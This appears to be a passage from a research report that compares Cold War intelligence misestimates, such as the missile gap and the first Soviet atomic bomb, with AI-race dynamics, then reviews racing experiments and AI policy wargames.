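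The journalist Fred Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure of 500 Soviet missiles. In a chapter reprinted with declassified CIA material in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, he traces the number to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. In July 1955, American observers at a Moscow air show counted 28 long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many, and the official forecast rose to 500 within a few years. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and concluded that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. When the bomber forecast collapsed, the Air Force's analysts kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

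The next table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers the agencies expected or believed there were in mid-1961. The figures come from an essay by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter in the same collection, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the declassified September 1961 estimate in the U.S. Department of State's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

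| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Low end of that range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

The true number was 4. The majority view of February 1960 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

When the agencies made their August 1960 estimate, nobody had found an operational Soviet launch site outside the test range. Air Force analysts thought that the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority, so they concluded that American intelligence was missing the sites. The Army's intelligence chief objected, in a footnote to the U.S. Department of State's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Roland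 Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. There was no sign of these workers or factories, but the CIA forecast 400 launchers by mid-1963.

Satellite photographs and a spy's reports settled the argument. The first successful Corona satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes had. In spring 1961, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovskiy told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September, analysts had good coverage of just over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, which was enough to convince everyone but the Air Force. The coverage also improved the analysts' forecasts. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91.

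Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1961, when the United States discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The Soviet figure is correct, but it counts launchers, and analysts established it only later. In September 1961, officials believed the number was 10 to 25. The American figure is plausible, given the American plan for 65, but the declassified estimates don't confirm it because they cover only Soviet forces. The paper also claims that the Air Force believed as early as 1959 that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles, but the Air Force's formal estimate for January 1960 was 10. The comparison of 40 to 4 also leaves out 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

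Their claim that the Soviets went more slowly because they knew they were ahead is doubtful too. American analysts concluded in 1961 that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that the Soviets were urgently developing a smaller one. A new missile exploded during a launch in October 1960, and the CIA's sources reported hundreds of people dead or injured. The commander of the Soviet missile forces died at the same time, officially in an air crash.

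The Air Force's analysts reasoned that any area nobody had photographed could contain missiles, much as a leader using maximin would. Even the Army's intelligence chief, who thought the Soviets had only an emergency capability at the start of 1960, considered it "prudent to assume" for planning purposes that they had operational missiles.

After 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. It had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead of the Soviet Union. Some were presumably already on order, and the Soviets were also building more. A later estimate from the U.S. Department of State put the Soviet total at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The American force remained far larger than the Soviet one even after the United States corrected its overestimate of Soviet strength.

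Earlier satellite photographs could have prevented much of the scare, but the Corona satellite program succeeded only on its fourteenth attempt. President Eisenhower had also stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months, partly because the Soviets protested and he hoped to negotiate arms control. When the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, it was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites.

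### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In the late 1940s, the United States was the only nuclear power, and a CIA office had to forecast how long this would last. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the office expected in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, it considered mid-1953 the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. It repeated this forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviets tested a bomb. Burr (2009) found that the office repeated it again on September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test.

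The forecast depended on a supposed Soviet shortage of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little ore of any kind. But a chemical engineer in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that a factory at Bitterfeld was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947, the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium.

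Wartime aerial photographs and shipping papers supported the engineer's reports. The CIA's analysts saw that the reports conflicted with the surveys, but they trusted the surveys and decided in June 1947 that the Soviets couldn't have enough uranium for a program of that size. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. They did not allow enough for what the Soviets had learned from spies, published information and German scientists, or for the Soviets' knowledge that a bomb would work. According to Burr, espionage alone saved the Soviets a year or two.

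The CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date it had given, but its most probable date was almost four years too late. None of the three decision rules calls for planning around the most probable date alone.

The United States did take one precaution, which was to build a system for detecting foreign atomic tests. Lewis Strauss, one of the officials in charge of atomic energy, wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and the Air Force had a basic version by spring 1949. On September 3, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles from the Soviet explosion. The system could not reveal a bomb before it was tested, but it cut the delay in detecting a test to a few days.

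The surprise contributed to NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. Burr also says that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. An accurate forecast might have given the United States more time to prepare, but it might also have started the arms race sooner. The Soviets kept their test secret because they didn't want to give the Americans a reason to accelerate.

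The United States was surprised again in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes. It also underestimated Soviet progress before Sputnik. It lost little time through that mistake, because it launched its own satellite four months later, but the shock helped make the missile gap believable.

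### Why the estimates went wrong

The analysts had little evidence and filled the gaps with assumptions. They overestimated the number of Soviet missiles when they started from what they thought the Soviets wanted, and predicted too late a date for the Soviet atomic bomb when they started from the uranium they thought the Soviets had. Similar mistakes are possible with AI. Someone who assumes that China wants superintelligence above all else will tend to see a close race, while someone who counts only the advanced chips China is known to have may see a wide lead.

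Competition for budgets pushed estimates of Soviet missiles upward, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one. Kaplan describes how Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took the complaint to the CIA's director. But the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, benefited from low estimates, and theirs were the most accurate. An agency's interest in its estimate is therefore a reason to check the estimate, but doesn't prove it wrong.

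The agencies had to put their disagreements in writing, which helped. Anyone who read the footnotes in 1960 could see that the Army and Navy expected a third as many missiles as the CIA did, and why. An AI company that leaves judging its lead to a single team, all of whom gain if the company keeps racing, would have no such record of disagreement.

Rivals may exaggerate their progress or hide it. Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact. Stalin, by contrast, hid the Soviet atomic bomb. An AI developer may likewise exaggerate its progress to impress investors or discourage competitors, or conceal it to avoid regulation and imitation.

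Underestimating a rival can also lead a government to overestimate it later. Gresham traces the American fear of "gaps" to the first Soviet atomic and thermonuclear tests. Officials who had been surprised by a rival's success had good reason to fear missing the next one more than raising a false alarm.

Showing that a rival has stopped is also much harder than showing that it has succeeded. The United States detected the first Soviet bomb within days, but it took nearly two years to confirm that the German program had stalled and four years to establish that the Soviets had few ICBMs. Bird and Bird call this the problem of proving a negative. Anthropic's condition for a delay is clear evidence that no competitor is close, which is hard to obtain for the same reason.

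These cases can't show which mistake is more common. People remember the German bomb and the missile gap partly because some of those involved later regretted what they had done, and they remember the Soviet test because nobody could ignore it. They are less likely to remember estimates that were about right, which make duller stories. An underestimate can also go unnoticed if the rival never reveals what it has. For example, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and other governments didn't realize how far its program had advanced.

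People sometimes repeat an error about a rival after evidence has contradicted it. In 1944, Goudsmit found that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was far from having a bomb. Yet in 2005, Steury wrote in the CIA's journal that Heisenberg was close to having one when American forces caught up with him.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these weapons posed little danger to the world while governments were developing them. An unnecessary missile wasted money and could do terrible harm if someone used it later, but an unsafe AI system could cause a disaster during development. A false alarm about a rival could therefore do much more damage in an AI race than it did in the 1950s.

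Biological weapons are a closer match. Soviet bioweapons scientists said fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance before safety, although the United States had already ended its own offensive program in 1969. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 100 people, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who misdate the leak to 1982. The leak killed people outside the program, but the harm was local, and a single leak doesn't show how much safer the program would have been without the fear of a race.

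Both the United States and the Soviet Union could build ICBMs, so the missile gap soon became a dispute about how many each had. In AI, by contrast, a developer with one very capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow, so its rivals mainly need to know how good the model is. Satellite photos of a data center under construction don't reveal that.

Software is easier to copy than weapons. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it did not test its own bomb until four years after the first American test. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. A theft could therefore make an estimate of a lead in AI out of date within a day.

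Companies also know different things about their rivals than governments do. They can test each other's products and hire each other's staff, which American analysts could never do with Stalin's laboratories. But they can't legally use spy planes or agents like Penkovskiy. The CIA needed years to prove that suspected missiles didn't exist, so a company is unlikely to prove that a rival has no secret model without help from its government or its rivals.

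A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, contrasts them with stealth bombers: America had them, and its enemies had slightly worse planes. Alexander expects AI to be more like the bombers, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI, unless AI suddenly begins to improve itself very fast.

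## How people behave in race experiments and wargames

Researchers can study races by having people race each other for money, or by asking officials and experts to act out an imagined AI crisis. They use these methods because they can't rerun history to find out, for example, how many missiles the United States would have built in the 1950s if it had known how few the Soviets had.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told each player that they represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned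 2.4 and the other 0.6.

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% cap, someone who won after choosing Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

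The paper's formulas give these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a 10% cap, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the opponent does. With the higher caps, each player does better by matching the other, which is the coordination problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe between AI firms. A player could also win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once in a nine-round race against an opponent who always chose Safe, with only a 10% risk of a setback even under the highest cap.

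### What predicted Unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to be more careful with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and expected each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

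The researchers added the group with the 10% cap after seeing the first results. It chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people do respond to a large enough difference in risk. But this group played months after the others, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. In regressions that control for nationality and for the link between paired players, no two groups differ significantly.

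After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Findings from such a search are exploratory, because it is more likely to turn up patterns that arose by chance.

The most robust pattern was that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. In the full models, an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round has a coefficient of about 0.6, which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The association is weaker in the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. There the coefficient is 0.28, which would raise an even chance to 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to the last move may therefore reflect a level of risk that the pair settled into early on.

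The evidence about being ahead or behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the model that includes each player's first-round choice, being one step further ahead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If position made no difference, a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in twenty. When the model leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.113).

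The effect shrinks or reverses after other kinds of rounds. The next table applies the first of these models to a player who would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level with the opponent. The last three rows are rougher than the first row because they add up several estimated coefficients.

| What happened in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|
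| Both chose Safe | 43% |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | 48% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 55% |

Being ahead may have made people more careful when the race was calm, but there is no sign of this once both sides were taking risks. In a simpler model without these combinations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

Players could get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, so the leaders had already taken more risks. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from their general willingness to take risks. Being ahead may make players more cautious than the data show, which may be why the effect looks stronger once the model includes the first-round choice. That choice also predicted later behavior, though only weakly in the full model. None of the models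 explains more than a small part of the variation in players' choices.

### A race in which everyone could see the lead

Players saw their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress after every round. The only thing they had to guess about the race itself was when it would end. Because players knew the size of their lead, the experiment doesn't test precautionary racing, in which someone races because their lead might be smaller than it looks.

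A lead is much easier to use when it is visible. An opponent who chose Unsafe while the leader chose Safe gained half a step, so a leader who was 1.5 steps ahead could choose Safe twice and be certain of staying ahead. An AI company deciding how much of its lead to give up for safety has to do the same calculation with only an estimate of that lead.

The experiment suggests why the missing information might matter. If people mostly copy what they see a rival do, a leader that can't see its rival has to guess the rival's move. If it guesses Unsafe and races, the rival may notice and race too, even if it had been going slowly until then. This is speculative, since the experiment can't show whether people assume the worst about a rival they can't see.

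A setback also wiped out only the winner's earnings, so losing was a way to stay safe. With a 90% cap, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn about 7 units each on average. A player who started with Safe and then copied an opponent who always chose Unsafe would finish half a step behind, face no risk and earn about 17. An AI disaster would harm the loser too, which removes this reason to come second. Everyone, including the leader, would have their own survival to think about, and the experiment leaves out any concern people have for others in the same danger.

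Even Safe players kept moving at two thirds of full speed, so nobody could pause. People playing for £2 may also behave differently from a government that fears for its security. A better test of precautionary racing would hide the opponent's progress for a few rounds, give the leader an unreliable estimate of it, and make a setback cost both players their earnings.

### Older experiments on races and contests

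Economists have run races in the laboratory, mostly to study research spending. In the model from *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. Zizzo's experiment, published in 2002 under the same main title, tested a version of this with people competing for a patent and found only limited support. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not bring the race close to a monopoly.

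In Zizzo's experiment, players who were behind kept trying when theory predicted they would ease off. If AI developers behave similarly, a leader shouldn't count on a moderate lead to discourage its rivals, even though some formal models of races suggest it might. But the experiment doesn't show whether those rivals would be careless, because players chose how much to invest, and a rival can work hard while still being careful.

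Research on contests deals more directly with risk. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the prize. This fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a capable laggard gambles when a bitter rival is about to win. In the same literature, the effect depends on the rules of the contest and on whether people have won or lost before. This research covers people who know they are trailing, and a leader that only fears it is behind may not act like them.

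A newer patent-race experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), separates position from past behavior by assigning players different starting positions. But its players also had complete information, so they had no reason to doubt their lead.

### Wargames about AI

Wargames can include the doubt that these experiments leave out, and their players are often people who might advise on a real decision. RAND, an American research institute, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which players act as the US president's senior national security advisers. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says RAND ran 52 of these two-hour games in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they played for more than 1,400 hours, which implies about 13 people per game.

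One scenario closely resembles the problem of an unsure leader. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games that began with American intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

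Players therefore had to judge two claims that they couldn't check. The Chinese timetable might have been unrealistic, and the company obviously stood to gain from its announcement. American officials faced a similar problem in judging the missile gap. The players wanted the government to understand frontier AI better, both at home and abroad, and to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage.

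Many of them recommended ways to help American companies before they had those answers. They often favored investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Like export controls, these measures could lengthen the American lead without requiring anyone to skip a safety test.

Players disagreed more sharply about what to fear. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or hinder China's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues don't say in their key takeaways how many players were in each camp. Enmity (e) produces the same split in the worked example.

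Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them is worrying if the first reports are wrong, because someone following them might discover the mistake. The Army's and Navy's footnotes on the missile gap came out of such a process.

In the game Intelligence Rising, typically four teams compete directly, representing AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, a race between the companies generally emerges. The teams playing companies often emphasize safety when they talk to governments but give it a low priority internally. If real companies did the same, a leader would learn little from a rival's promise to be careful and would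 need to see what the rival does internally.

In the game, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. These attacks lend some support to Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race could end in war. But players suffer no real harm if they lose a simulated war, so a game may make an attack look more likely than it is.

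### How far games count as evidence

According to an article on War on the Rocks, a website about defense and foreign policy, a wargame is valuable partly because it shows how and why people reach their decisions, especially if the organizers run it only once or twice. Players bring habits and assumptions from their careers that might never come up in an interview, and a discussion after the game can reveal them. By this standard, the reasoning of RAND's players is more informative than their recommendations.

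Six games are too few to estimate how often groups would make a given choice. Even if no group in six independent games had recommended slowing down, the true rate of that recommendation could be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The groups also weren't a random sample of future decision-makers. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations, but they cover many different crises, so they can't simply be combined as evidence about racing.

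The organizers' choice of scenario also determines much of the result. If a game opens with a Chinese program due to finish within 12 months, players know from the start that the race may be close. Changing the roles can also change the result. The AI Futures Project has run one exercise with an unusually competent and worried American government, and another in which China had those qualities. Such games are useful for exploring what might follow from an assumption, but they can't show whether the assumption is true.

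Organizers could test how much a leader's doubt matters by running the same scenario many times and changing only the intelligence about the rival. This is expensive with human players, and according to War on the Rocks, repetition removes some but never all of the quirks of individual players. AI players would be cheaper, but they make things up in long games, their answers depend on the prompt's wording, and a thousand games played by one model might mostly show how that model behaves.
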